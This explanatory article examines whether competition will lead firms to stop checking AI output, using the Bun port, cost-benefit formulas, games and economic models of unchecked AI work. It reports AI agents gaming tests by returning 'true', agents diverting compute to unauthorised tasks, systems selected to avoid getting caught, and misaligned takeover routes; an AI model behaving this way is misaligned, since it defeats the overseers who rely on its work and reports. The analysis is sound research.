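# Will firms stop checking the output of advanced AI, and what would that mean for catastrophic risk?

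## What is the claim that firms will stop checking AI output?

Firms that use artificial intelligence (AI) to write software or draft documents commonly have people check the results. Some economists and AI safety researchers expect this practice to decline. They argue that once AI does a job better than people do, human checks mostly add cost and delay, and firms that stop checking will take business from those that continue. Several of them add that people would then lose track of what AI systems are doing, which would raise the chance of a catastrophe. A reader can accept the economic argument without accepting the claim about catastrophe, which depends on how AI systems behave, or vice versa.

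The question has become practical first in software. In May 2026 Jarred Sumner, the creator of Bun, a popular program for running JavaScript code, used Anthropic's AI model Claude to translate all of Bun from one programming language, Zig, into another, Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes about 64 copies of Claude working at once over 11 days and writing, at their peak, some 1,300 lines a minute. The finished change added just over a million lines. At an assumed, brisk pace of 500 lines an hour, one engineer would need about 2,000 hours to review it, which would have turned an 11-day job into a year-long one. Sumner puts the AI bill at around $165,000 and thinks three engineers would have needed about a year to do the job by hand. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, so this is an insider's account, but the estimate of reviewing time depends only on the size of the change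 and the assumed pace.

### Four kinds of checking

Sumner did check the code. Verification means checking whether an AI's output or action is correct and does what its users intended, before or after they use it. The Bun project used four kinds of verification.

One way to check AI work is to review every output. Other copies of Claude did this, two for every piece of code. They saw only the change itself and were told to assume it was wrong, and among other things they caught a memory error in code that compiled cleanly and looked plausible. Another way is sampling, which means examining some of the work and trusting the rest on that basis. Sumner tried the process on three files before running it on all 1,448, and for most of the 11 days he read through outputs looking for problems. A third way is automated testing, which compares the output's behaviour with expectations set in advance.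 Bun already had a test suite that makes nearly 1.4 million individual checks on Linux, and Sumner merged the new code only after the suite passed on all six platforms and he had confirmed that the tests were really running.

The last kind is monitoring after release, or in Bun's case after the merge into the main codebase. The team used fuzzers, programs that feed software odd inputs, to run Bun's parsers 100 billion times, which led to around 15 proposed fixes for people to review. The team has also fixed all 19 known regressions, things that worked before the port but not after it. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently, which a reader comparing the two versions could easily miss.

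The cost of human reading grows in proportion to the volume of output, while a test suite, once written, costs little to run again. The prediction that firms will stop checking is most plausible for human reading of every output and least plausible for automated tests. The practice that matters for risk is unverified deployment, which means using AI output without a check that can catch its important errors. A firm can give up human review entirely and still avoid unverified deployment if its other checks are good enough.

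The AI team at StrongDM, a security software company, has a rule that people must not review code (McCarthy, 2026, *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*). Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) says the rule in effect treats human review as "an obstacle, not a safeguard". The team's early AI agents had passed narrow tests by writing code that just returned "true", so the team now keeps its test scenarios outside the codebase and uses AI to estimate how often the software would satisfy a user. The product manages user permissions, and Willison (2026), in *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software without even looking at the code*, remarks that security software is the last place he would expect to find unreviewed AI code.

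A team at OpenAI adopted a milder version of the policy, in which human review is optional. Lopopolo (2026) reports in *Harness engineering* that the firm's Codex agents wrote about a million lines of code for an internal product, and that human capacity for quality assurance became the bottleneck. The team reasoned that "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". Lopopolo adds that the same policy would be irresponsible where output is low. Skipping review was also less risky because the product was a beta with hundreds of internal users, for whom a bug is a nuisance.

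### Terms the argument relies on

A dominant strategy is a choice that is best for a firm whatever its rivals do. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a small game that shows how demanding this condition is. Two AI developers each play either safe or unsafe throughout, and one that plays unsafe loses its winnings with probability *p*. The average earnings under the game's payoffs are as follows.

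| If the rival plays | Playing safe earns | Playing unsafe earns (*p* = 0.3) | Playing unsafe earns (*p* = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 59 | 85.1 | 36.5 |
| Unsafe | 5.4 | 47.6 | 20.4 |

When *p* is 0.3, playing unsafe earns more in both rows, so it is dominant. When *p* is 0.7, it earns more only against an unsafe rival, so neither two careful developers nor two careless ones would have a reason to change. Playing unsafe stops being dominant at a *p* of about 0.515, and playing safe becomes dominant above about 0.921. The game models races to develop AI and its payoffs are assumed, so these thresholds can't be applied to real firms. But the same reasoning applies to checking. The strongest form of the claim is that skipping the check becomes a dominant strategy, which can be true only if the firm's own expected loss from a failure is small compared with what it gains by skipping.

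The words "the firm's own" exclude externalities, which are costs that fall on people other than the decider, who therefore does not count them. If a bank's unchecked AI disrupts a payment system, customers of other banks bear part of the damage, and that part does not raise *p* for the bank that caused it.

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues something other than what its owners or users intend. StrongDM's agents did something similar, on a small and harmless scale, when they cheated by satisfying the test while ignoring its purpose. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) uses a stricter definition, under which an aligned AI has goals compatible with the long-run flourishing of humankind. An AI that faithfully serves a reckless owner would be aligned under the first definition but not the second.

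A catastrophic-risk estimate, informally called "p(doom)", is a stated probability that AI causes human extinction, permanent human disempowerment or harm on a comparable scale. Growiec and Prettner note that people who quote a p(doom) typically mean only extinction within this century, so two people who give the same number may not agree.

### The argument, step by step

Set out in full, the argument runs:

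1. AI becomes better than people at the work.
2. Human checking of that work stays slow and costly.
3. Firms that skip the check undercut firms that pay for it.
4. So human checking disappears.
5. So errors and misaligned behaviour go unseen.
6. So catastrophe becomes likelier.

Premise 1 is a technological forecast. Premises 2 to 4 are economic, and someone could test them with data on costs, prices and staffing without any view on what AI systems are likely to do. Premises 5 and 6 concern AI behaviour. They require that the systems go wrong in ways that matter and that nothing else catches the failures.

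Even if 4 is true, 5 may not be, because a firm could stop human checking and still catch nearly all important errors with tests and AI reviewers. Catastrophe would also require more than unnoticed errors, since an economy can absorb a great many of them if they are small and someone can reverse them.

The first premise is also in tension with the fifth. An AI that is better than people at a job makes fewer mistakes at it, so the average loss from dropping the check may be tiny. Dropping it may even reduce errors if tired reviewers introduce their own. The safety worry therefore has to rest on failures that are rare and severe, or on misaligned behaviour that looks like good work. A manager who goes by the firm's past error rate would drop the check, and that measure would support the decision.

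### Who has made it

The argument began as a reply to Holden Karnofsky, who suggested in 2011 that advanced AI could be a safer "tool" that works out what to do and leaves people to do it, much as Google Maps proposes a route. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the essayist Gwern answered that competition would lead to people being removed from the process. His main reason is Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that says the slowest step of a process increasingly limits its overall speed as the other steps get faster. Suppose an AI needs nine hours for a task and a person needs one hour to check it, so the check takes a tenth of the total time. If the AI's share shrinks to six minutes, the same check takes ten-elevenths of the time, and dropping it makes the process eleven times as fast. The pressure to remove the check therefore grows as the AI improves, even if the check works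 as well as before.

Gwern also argues that human overseers eventually introduce more errors than they fix. His best example is "advanced chess", in which a person and a program play as a team. The human partner once helped a good deal by choosing among the program's suggested moves, but from around 2007 human mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick, increasingly decided who won. Chess is a favourable example for this argument because its rules are fixed and the result is never in dispute. Gwern accepts that regulation and the fear of extreme losses could slow or stop the handover to AI in some places.

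Two later essays moved the argument from single firms to whole societies. Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes a slow catastrophe in which people use AI to pursue goals that are easy to measure, at the expense of more important ones that are hard to measure. This concerns the quality of checks as well as their number, because a test of the wrong thing will keep passing bad work. Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) describes a "production web". Companies that automate their management pull ahead, others follow, and the automated companies come to trade mainly with one another. Eventually audits yield little insight, and even board members can't tell whether the companies still serve human interests. Critch stresses that it makes no difference which company automates first, so persuading one to hold back would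 change little. In one variant, governments demand better reporting, but countries with looser rules then outgrow the rest. Critch credits two precursors from 2016, Armstrong's work on AI companies racing to the bottom on safety standards and Scott Alexander's "ascended economy" of firms that run without people.

The AI safety researcher Hendrycks (2023) makes the most direct statement about checking, in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. In his account, people check AI output carefully at first, but after months or years of finding nothing to correct, "oversight will be removed in the name of efficiency". Companies and countries that resist lose out to those that don't. Hendrycks presents this as a hypothetical story, so it is evidence of how the process might go, not that it will happen. Unlike the other versions, his also argues that competition selects among the AI systems themselves,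 favouring those with weaker constraints, such as an instruction not to get caught breaking the law rather than an instruction not to break it. If he is right, premises 3 and 5 have a common cause, because competition both leads people to remove the checks and makes the systems more in need of checking.

Economists took up the subject in earnest in 2026. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) models an economy in which scarce human time limits checking and unverified deployment becomes "privately rational". Growiec and Prettner's formal work concerns the welfare stakes of AI takeover, but they argue verbally for why people would hand over decisions. They argue that when many parties decide independently, each gains by giving AI more authority, through lower costs, higher productivity or a larger market share. Some would prefer to keep some discretion, but competition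 from rivals willing to give it up forces them to do the same. Human decisions that are orders of magnitude slower than the machines' would also hold back growth across the economy, and Growiec and Prettner think such a large opportunity would not go unused for long. They distinguish this economic route to takeover from a second, in which a misaligned AI seizes control for its own ends. The economic route needs no ill intent, and neither does the wider thesis of gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over society by small steps.

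Growiec and Prettner's argument is about decisions, and it applies to some kinds of checking more than others. A reviewer who must approve each action before it happens is making decisions, and slows everything down just as they describe. Someone who samples last week's output doesn't slow anything down, so competition pushes firms to cut that job only to save the wage. Their claim that competition forces reluctant firms to follow their rivals also assumes that a fully automated firm is still cheaper to run after it pays for its own failures. They do not argue for that assumption, and much of the disagreement is about whether it holds.

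One objection is that checking stays valuable because customers will pay for output that a firm can vouch for. Catalini himself, in an interview with Murray titled *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs*, predicts that the companies that can understand and underwrite the risks will be the ones that profit. The other objection is that checking becomes cheap for firms, because the progress that lets AI write a million lines in 11 days also lets it review them.

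## When does a firm gain by skipping the check?

A firm gains by skipping a check when checking an output costs more than the loss it prevents on average. That average includes the outputs where the check catches nothing, because the firm pays to check those too.

Suppose an AI gets a share *p* of its outputs wrong, and a checker catches a share *d* of those errors. Each uncaught error does harm worth *L*. The firm bears only a share *s* of that harm, its internalised share, and the rest falls on other people. The firm therefore loses *p* × *d* × *s* × *L* on average when it skips one check.

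The costs have two parts. The firm pays *c* for the check itself, which for human review is mostly the reviewer's time. Checkers also reject work that was fine. An output is good with probability 1 − *p*, the checker wrongly rejects a share *f* of good outputs, and each wrongful rejection costs *K*, because someone redoes the work or replaces a right answer with a wrong one. So checking pays when:

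*p* × *d* × *s* × *L* > *c* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *K*

The numbers in the next table are illustrative. In every row, a check costs $20, catches 80% of errors and never rejects good work.

| AI's error rate | Harm per error | Share the firm pays | Average saving per check | Does a $20 check pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $1,000 | 100% | $40 | Yes |
| 0.5% | $1,000 | 100% | $4 | No |
| 0.5% | $1 million | 1% | $40 | Yes |
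| 0.5% | $1 million | 0.1% | $4 | No |

With $1,000 errors that the firm pays for in full, the break-even error rate is 2.5%. If the AI improves from a 5% error rate to 0.5%, it falls below that threshold, and the firm stops checking for the reason given in the argument. In the last two rows, the AI is equally good and only the firm's share of the harm differs. The firm breaks even when that share is 0.5%. The last row is worrying because a $20 check would prevent $4,000 of harm on average, yet the firm would lose money by paying for it. Catalini and colleagues call this the "economic blind spot", in which the firm bets that its own cost of failure is below the cost of verification, and the rest of the economy bears the remaining risk.

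An AI can therefore be far better than people at a job and still be worth checking. In the third row, a person doing the same work might make ten times as many mistakes, and checking the AI would still save more than it costs. A firm can also gain by skipping the check when the AI is worse than people. If the AI errs 10% of the time and a person errs 5% of the time, but each error costs only $50 to fix, a $20 check saves just $4 on average, so the firm gains by skipping it.

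Private and total losses also differ inside firms. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification Under AI*, model an employee who can do a task by hand, pass it to an AI, or pass it to an AI and check the result. In their main numerical example, the employee gets the task right 75% of the time and the AI only 65%. When the task fails rather than succeeds, the employee loses 14 units and the employer 26. Delegating without checking therefore leaves the employee 1.4 units worse off on average through extra failures. An employee who finds the work more of a burden than that, and who checks too poorly to gain by checking, will rationally hand in the AI's work unread. The employer then loses 2.6 units on average and recovers only 30% of the effort saved. Small changes in ability can also make an employee switch suddenly from doing everything by hand to delegating everything.

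### What happens to the check as the AI improves

The rule applies separately to each kind of check. Automated tests cost so little that they are worth running even when errors are very rare, but the errors they catch reduce the value of human review. If tests catch 80% of an AI's errors, an original error rate of 5% falls to 1% before human review, and in the $1,000 case a $20 review then saves only $8 on average. The model in *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) leads to a similar rule for upgrades: a stronger check is worth buying only if the extra errors it stops would cost more than the extra fee.

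Reviewers can also vary how long they check. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) treats checking as a search in which the chance of finding an error rises quickly at first and then levels off. In its example, an error takes five minutes to find on average, ten minutes to fix, and ten hours to undo if it escapes review. Checking is then worthwhile only when the AI's error rate is above about 0.85%. Above that threshold, the best checking time falls as the AI improves, from about 12 minutes at a 10% error rate to about 4 minutes at 2%. Because reviewers spend less time checking a better AI, the work gets faster, but errors keep escaping at the same 0.85% rate until the AI is good enough that checking stops.

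As errors become rarer, the checker may also catch a smaller share of them. When developers set face-recognition systems to make fewer false matches, the remaining ones tend to be harder to spot. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition algorithm and its security configuration* (2026), the share that human reviewers caught fell by more than half at the strictest setting. The value of a check depends on the error rate *p* times the share caught *d*, so if both fall, that value shrinks faster than the error rate does. In the second row of the table, halving *d* cuts the saving from $4 to $2. Keeping reviewers attentive is a separate problem. Knowledge at Wharton reports research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon in which motivating careful review costs more as errors become rarer.

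A firm's decision to check also depends on its estimate of the error rate, which may be wrong. Lijo gave an AI reviewer financial briefs to check, 30% of which contained a planted error. When he told it the true rate, no wrong figure got through. When he told it the rate was 3%, it checked nothing in 29 of 40 briefs, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. In his model, the loss from believing an AI is ten times more reliable than it is can reach 33.5 minutes per task, compared with about 7 minutes for believing it is ten times less reliable.

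### When human review lowers accuracy

Review can lower accuracy even when it is free. Suppose an AI is right 95% of the time, and a reviewer fixes 40% of its errors but also overturns 5% of its correct answers. The fixes add 2 percentage points and the wrongly overturned answers remove 4.75, so accuracy falls to 92.25%.

Review raises accuracy only if *p* × *d* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *f*, where *p* is the AI's error rate, *d* is the chance that the reviewer rejects a bad output, and *f* is the chance that the reviewer rejects a good one. At a 5% error rate, the reviewer has to be more than 19 times as likely to reject a bad output as a good one. At 0.5%, the reviewer has to be more than 199 times as likely, so even one who catches every error will lower accuracy if they also wrongly overturn 1% of the good outputs.

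Doctors reading images of the ear come close to this case. Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy Across Clinician Experience Levels*, had 13 clinicians diagnose 100 images, first alone and three months later with an AI's suggestions. Alone, the AI got 95.0% of the main diagnoses right. With its help, professors reached 89.7%, senior residents 93.8% and junior residents 86.6%. All three groups did much better than they had unaided, but still worse than the AI. In the 104 cases where clinicians had first disagreed with the AI and then rejected its answer, they were right only 33 times. The test was small, and the researchers kept only images on which two specialists agreed, which may have removed the hard cases where a second opinion helps most.

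People resist good advice along with bad. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) examined over 41,000 judgments from ten datasets, covering tasks from spotting skin cancer to spotting deepfakes. When people disagreed with an AI that was right (21% of all cases), they switched to its answer only 34% of the time. When they disagreed with an AI that was wrong (13% of cases), they kept their own answer 80% of the time. So out of every 100 cases, there were 34 disagreements, and advised people ended up right in about 17 or 18 of them. Always taking the AI's answer would have been right in 21.

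Berger and colleagues also tested an arrangement in which a person and the AI judge separately and a second person breaks ties. It beat the usual arrangement in all ten datasets, by about 4.5 percentage points overall. The tiebreakers rejected fewer of the AI's wrong answers, 47% compared with 80%, but they accepted 71% of its right ones. Under the break-even rule, the lower *f* more than made up for the lower *d*. The arrangement needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases.

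AI reviewers can have the same fault. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), a model reviewing its own answers rejected 35% of the correct ones and did not significantly improve accuracy. These rejections did little damage only because the model revising the answers mostly left them unchanged.

Human review need not make results worse. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) shows that someone who weighed all the evidence correctly would never do worse than the AI alone. But real people misjudge the weights. They may give the AI too little credit, or count the same evidence twice when the AI relies on facts they already had. Kong and colleagues fitted their model to data on 643 people answering multiple-choice questions with an AI's help. That help raised people's accuracy by 21 percentage points,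 even though they gave the AI only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, was more accurate alone than when a person worked with it, while a weaker model was about as accurate either way.

Pooled results point the same way, though they may not fully carry over to current systems. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments. When the person was better than the AI, the two together beat the person alone by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, they fell short of the AI alone by 0.54, according to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026). Those experiments ended in 2023, however, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the ones from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect in either direction. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a meta-analysis that adds new studies automatically, puts the average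 shortfall of human-AI teams against their better member at 0.35 (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52).

There are exceptions, in which people working with AI do better than the AI alone. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people reviewing court cases with an AI generally did better than either could alone, and they caught most of the AI's mistakes. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people who could consult two AI systems answered 81.7% of questions correctly, while the better of the two systems answered about three-quarters correctly. People rarely overruled both systems, so they helped mostly by choosing between them. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyses 74 earlier studies and finds tentative signs that human–AI teams do better when people learn afterwards whether they were right.

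Average accuracy is also the wrong measure when some errors cost much more than others. The reviewer who cut accuracy from 95% to 92.25% could still save the firm money. If each AI error the reviewer fixes would have cost the firm $100,000, and each good answer the reviewer spoils costs $1,000, the review saves $2,000 per output on average and loses $47.50. A firm that looked only at accuracy would drop this very profitable check.

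### Does competition make skipping dominant?

The break-even rule describes a firm deciding alone, but the claim that skipping is a dominant strategy also involves what rivals do. Suppose two competing firms earn the following profits, which are again illustrative.

| | Rival verifies | Rival skips |
|---|---|---|
| Firm verifies | 10 | 3 |
| Firm skips | 14 | 6 |

If only one firm skips the check, it can cut its price and win customers, so it earns 14 and its careful rival earns 3. If both skip, neither has the advantage and both suffer the failures, so each earns 6. Skipping is the dominant strategy because it earns a firm more whatever its rival does. Both firms therefore skip, although each would earn 10 if both verified.

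Suppose a firm that skips the check must pay 5 for the harm it risks. Skipping then earns 9 against a rival that verifies and 1 against a rival that skips, so each firm does better by verifying, whatever its rival does. The charge causes this change without any change in the AI or its reviewers. Any charge above 4 would have the same effect. With a charge between 3 and 4, each firm does best by doing the opposite of its rival.

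Whether a firm gains by skipping the check depends on the charge it expects for doing so. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models a firm that complies only if compliance costs less than the probability of detection times the fine and other losses. If the authorities catch one careless firm in ten, an expected charge of 5 requires a penalty of 50. This calculation doesn't show whether courts and insurers impose anything close to that.

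Whether skipping is dominant also depends heavily on the 3 in the table, which is what a firm earns by verifying when its rival skips. If a careless firm's failures drove its customers to the careful one and raised that payoff to 8, skipping would no longer be dominant, even without a charge. One firm would skip, and the other would verify and profit from being reliable. Anyone who says that competition forces firms to stop checking is assuming that customers can't tell careful firms from careless ones or don't care which they use.

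The game leaves out harm to everyone else. Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, includes it in a model of a whole economy. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026), AI agents divert some of their computing power to unauthorised tasks, and the more they divert in total, the more likely a loss that hits all firms becomes. Each investor ignores this effect because one firm barely changes the total. A small coordinated shift of spending from AI capacity to verification can therefore leave people better off. Verifying more while keeping capacity the same may not make them better off, because it raises wages, which makes useful AI work less profitable and brings back part of the diversion.

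### Why sampling often beats checking everything or nothing

Sampling is useful because outputs differ in risk and because firms don't know the error rate in advance. If every output carried the same known risk, then under the break-even rule a firm would do best to check all of them or none.

Suppose an AI produces 1,000 outputs a day with an error rate of 0.5%, and each error costs the firm $1,000. As before, a check costs $20 and catches 80% of errors. Checking everything costs $20,000 and saves $4,000. But suppose the AI assigns low confidence to 100 of the outputs, and these contain 4.1 of the day's 5 expected errors. Checking only those costs $2,000 and saves $3,280, which is better for the firm than checking everything or checking nothing.

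Firms need a way to identify the risky outputs, and an average score can hide them. In *The Checking Problem* (2026), one model averaged 92.7% across a set of office tasks but scored only 31.9% on reconciling accounts. If a tool's outputs come with no indication of confidence, reviewers can't start with the lowest-confidence ones.

A good scheme spot-checks unflagged cases as well as auditing the flagged ones. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) gives a procedure for this. A person audits every decision whose confidence score falls below a threshold, and a random fraction of the others, say 5%. Each error found in a 5% spot check suggests about 20 among the unflagged decisions, so the procedure raises the threshold sharply and sends more work to the auditors. An error among the flagged decisions lowers the threshold slightly. Over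 time, the share of errors that go uncaught settles at the level the firm has chosen. This holds even if the confidence scores are poor, though poor scores mean more auditing.

The guarantee has limits that matter for rare failures. It assumes that auditors correct every error they see, and it limits the share of errors that escape, counting all errors equally regardless of harm. It also tightens only as errors accumulate. With 5% spot checks and a typical small step size of 0.05, the formula guarantees the target to within one percentage point after 4,000 errors, which takes 800,000 decisions at an error rate of 0.5%. Gibbs and colleagues offer a variant for rare errors, but it controls a different measure.

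*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates payment errors in SNAP, the American food-assistance programme, and shows that reviewing cases the AI did not flag can help. When the AI detected fewer errors than expected, reviewing only the flagged cases brought 17 jurisdictions to their target. Adding ordinary review of the other cases raised that number to 25. The AI could not detect some kinds of error, however well it performed on the rest.

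A firm can also do better by checking part of each output than by checking all or none of it. Lijo's AI reviewer could look up as many as nine lines of company accounts for each brief. He counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 600 minutes. Combining these figures with the share of errors the reviewer caught gives the following average losses, in minutes.

| Lookups per brief | Errors caught | Cost at a 2% error rate | Cost at 5% | Cost at 10% |
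|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 12 min | 30 min | 60 min |
| 1 | 32% | 11.2 min | 23.4 min | 43.8 min |
| 3 | 48% | 15.2 min | 24.6 min | 40.2 min |
| 9 | 100% | 27 min | 27 min | 27 min |

A single lookup is cheapest at 2% and 5%, because the reviewer tended to pick the most suspicious line first. By 10%, a full check is clearly best. When the reviewer could choose how many lookups to make, it made either none or all nine in 96% of cases. The advantage of partial checking is small here, and it was measured on 25 faulty briefs at each level of effort.

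The case for checking at random is stronger when whoever does the work can respond to the checks. Cutting corners is safe if the firm never inspects, but if it always inspects, nobody cuts corners and the inspections are no longer worth their cost. Economists call this an inspection game, and its solution is to inspect some of the time, unpredictably. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) notes that, perversely, heavier penalties for cutting corners lead the inspector to inspect less, and the amount of corner-cutting depends only on the inspector's own costs and rewards.

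A firm can also use sampling to find out whether it can safely stop checking. Frequent failures show up after a few audits. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) calculates that if a quarter of outputs would fail an audit, 17 audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If one output in 200 would fail, it takes about 920 audits to reach the same chance.

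Showing that errors are rare enough to ignore is harder still. Lijo points out that the number of consecutive clean checks a firm needs to be 95% confident that the AI's error rate is below break-even is roughly three divided by the break-even rate. For the $1,000 errors in the first table, where break-even is 2.5%, that means about 120 checks at a cost of $2,400. For $1 million errors, break-even is one in 40,000, so the firm would need about 120,000 clean checks, costing $2.4 million. It would have to start again if a new version of the AI behaved differently.

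## Why might checking shrink across a whole economy?

The break-even rule takes the price of a check as given, which is reasonable for one firm because its choices barely affect what reviewers earn or how many good reviewers there are. But if all firms automate at once, they may change both. Catalini and colleagues built their model to study this case. They argue that growing computing power keeps cutting the cost of having AI do a task, while the cost of having a person check the result stays high or rises. The economy then uses much more AI work than people can afford to check.

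The February 2026 paper that presents the model only sketches the mathematics of several extensions and leaves the full treatment to an update. MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow's AI economy, what's the role of humans?* (2026) still described it as a new working paper in June, and the lab's own page listed no later version in July.

### The cost of doing and the cost of checking

Catalini and colleagues place every task in the economy on a line from 0 to 1, with harder-to-automate tasks further along. A task's position is i, and the cost of having AI do it is:

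c_A = i / K_C

The scale of automation, K_C, combines computing power with the knowledge that AI systems can reuse. Doubling K_C halves each task's automation cost, c_A. Firms automate a task when c_A is below w, the wage of the person who would otherwise do it.

The cost of having a person check the task is:

c_H = w × t_fb / S

The feedback delay, t_fb, is the time it takes to find out whether an output is right. A compiler reveals some errors in milliseconds, while a bad venture-capital investment can take years to show. S is the stock of human experience, which lets a reviewer foresee a result without waiting for it. The wage appears again because reviewers have to be paid. A firm pays for the check only if c_H is below its verification budget, B, the most it will spend on checking a task. B has the same role as the average loss prevented in the break-even rule.

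Comparing c_A with w and c_H with B sorts all work into four zones.

| | Affordable to check | Too costly to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe industrial zone: AI does the work and people check it | Runaway risk zone: AI does the work and nobody checks it |
| **Too costly to automate** | Artisan zone: people do work that others can check | Pure tacit zone: people do work that others can't affordably check |

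The verifiable share, s_v, is the share of tasks in the safe industrial zone. The measurability gap is the share of tasks that AI can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to check.

Suppose w = 1, S = 2 and B = 0.3, and harder tasks also have slower feedback, so t_fb = i. A check then costs i/2, which is below B for the first 60% of tasks. The table shows what happens as computing power grows and then as reviewers lose half their experience.

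| K_C | S | Tasks automated | Tasks affordable to check | Automated and unchecked | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2 | 40% | 60% | 0% | −0.2 |
| 2 | 2 | 100% | 60% | 40% | 0.4 |
| 2 | 1 | 100% | 30% | 70% | 0.7 |

Unchecked work appears in the second row only because AI has become cheap enough to use on tasks that were always hard to check. People are no worse at checking than in the first row, and firms are no more careless.

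The gap can mislead because it subtracts one total from another even when the two cover different tasks. Suppose instead that the easiest tasks to automate have the slowest feedback, so that t_fb = 1 − i. At K_C = 0.4, AI does the first 40% of tasks and people can afford to check only the other 60%. Nobody checks anything the AI does, yet the gap is still −0.2. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge that the danger comes from the unchecked tasks, not the net figure, but their equation for alignment uses the net figure and would show no problem in this case.

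### How unchecked work does damage

Unchecked work is harmful in the model only if it is also misaligned. The amount of such work is:

X_A = (1 − τ)(1 − s_v)L_a

L_a is the amount of AI labour in use, and τ is alignment, which runs from 0 to 1. Here s_v covers only automated tasks, so it is the share of AI work that people can afford to check. If firms use 100 units of AI labour, people can afford to check 60% of it and alignment is 0.9, then X_A is 0.1 × 0.4 × 100, or 4 units. Catalini and colleagues call X_A a "Trojan Horse" externality because it looks like useful output while using up real resources. Their examples include software that passes all its tests but has a serious hidden vulnerability.

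They assume that AI labour grows in proportion to computing power. So once AI does every task, ten times the computing power means ten times the leak, even if the share of output that is checked and the alignment of the systems stay the same.

Alignment also changes over time. Human effort raises it and a positive gap lowers it:

change in τ = (1 − τ) × T − τ × η × gap

T is the share of human time spent steering and checking AI, and η is how quickly alignment decays for a given gap. The two forces balance when τ = T / (T + η × gap). With η = 1, the balance points and resulting leaks per 100 units of AI labour are as follows.

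| Human time T | Alignment at a gap of 0.4 | Leak | Alignment at a gap of 0.7 | Leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 32 | 0.13 | 61 |
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 18 | 0.42 | 41 |

Five times as much human effort cuts the leak by a little under half at the smaller gap and by a third at the larger one. If people stop steering and checking altogether while a gap remains, alignment decays towards zero. At a gap of 0.4, it would halve about every 1.7 units of time, though the model doesn't specify how long a unit is.

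### Why good reviewers might become scarce

So far S has been a fixed number. Catalini and colleagues expect it to fall, because people learn to judge work partly by doing it, and AI takes over the routine work on which juniors learn. They call this the "Missing Junior Loop". In its simple form:

change in S = T_m + T_sim − d × S

Experience, S, settles at (T_m + T_sim) / d, where T_m is the time people spend on routine work, T_sim is the time they spend on simulated practice, and d is the rate at which experience is lost. If d is 0.2 and people spend 0.4 of their time on routine work and none on simulated practice, S settles at 2, as in the first two rows of the example. If automation halves the routine work, S falls to 1 and the unchecked share rises from 40% to 70%.

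Simulated practice can make up the shortfall. In this example, S would return to 2 if people spent 0.2 of their time on it. But Catalini and colleagues see a limit, because AI can also learn any task that people can simulate perfectly. Simulation can teach a novice what experts already know, but nothing beyond that.

The equation also leaves out what people learn from checking AI work, since time spent checking adds nothing to S. If people spent half their time checking, and an hour of it taught them 40% as much as an hour of routine work, that alone would make up for the lost practice. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) uses a different account of learning, in which novices pick up skills by working beside an expert. On that account, a junior who reviews AI output with a senior colleague might still learn the job, and the danger is that firms stop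 hiring juniors.

Experts may also speed up automation by checking. A lawyer's corrections to an AI's contract, for example, can become training data for the next AI. Catalini and colleagues call this the "Codifier's Curse". Suppose that K_C is 0.4 and experts' corrections raise the stock of reusable knowledge by half. K_C then rises to 0.6 with no new hardware, and automation reaches the last of the tasks that people can afford to check. Any further rise in K_C produces unchecked work. Experts as a group might prefer to withhold their corrections, but any expert who did so alone would lose the fee to someone else.

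The same corrections could also make checking cheaper. A good record of past errors shows reviewers where to look, and Catalini and colleagues list audit records and incident registries among the things that shorten feedback delays. Experts' corrections could therefore widen or narrow the gap, depending on which effect is stronger. The core model leaves this feedback out, so it can't be used to determine which is stronger.

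### Why firms rely on others to check

When one firm works out how to check AI-written contracts, its tools and methods can help every other firm check theirs. Each firm pays the full cost of its own effort but gets only part of the benefit, so each has a reason to wait for someone else to do the work. Firms that ignore this benefit to outsiders check too little, as do the firms in the last section that ignore harm to outsiders.

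Catalini and colleagues describe the problem in a footnote. Each firm raises its effort until a little more would cost as much as the damage it would prevent, but it counts only a fraction of that damage. If the cost of an extra unit of effort rises in proportion to the effort already made, and each unit prevents the same damage, a firm that counts 10% of the damage makes 10% of the ideal effort.

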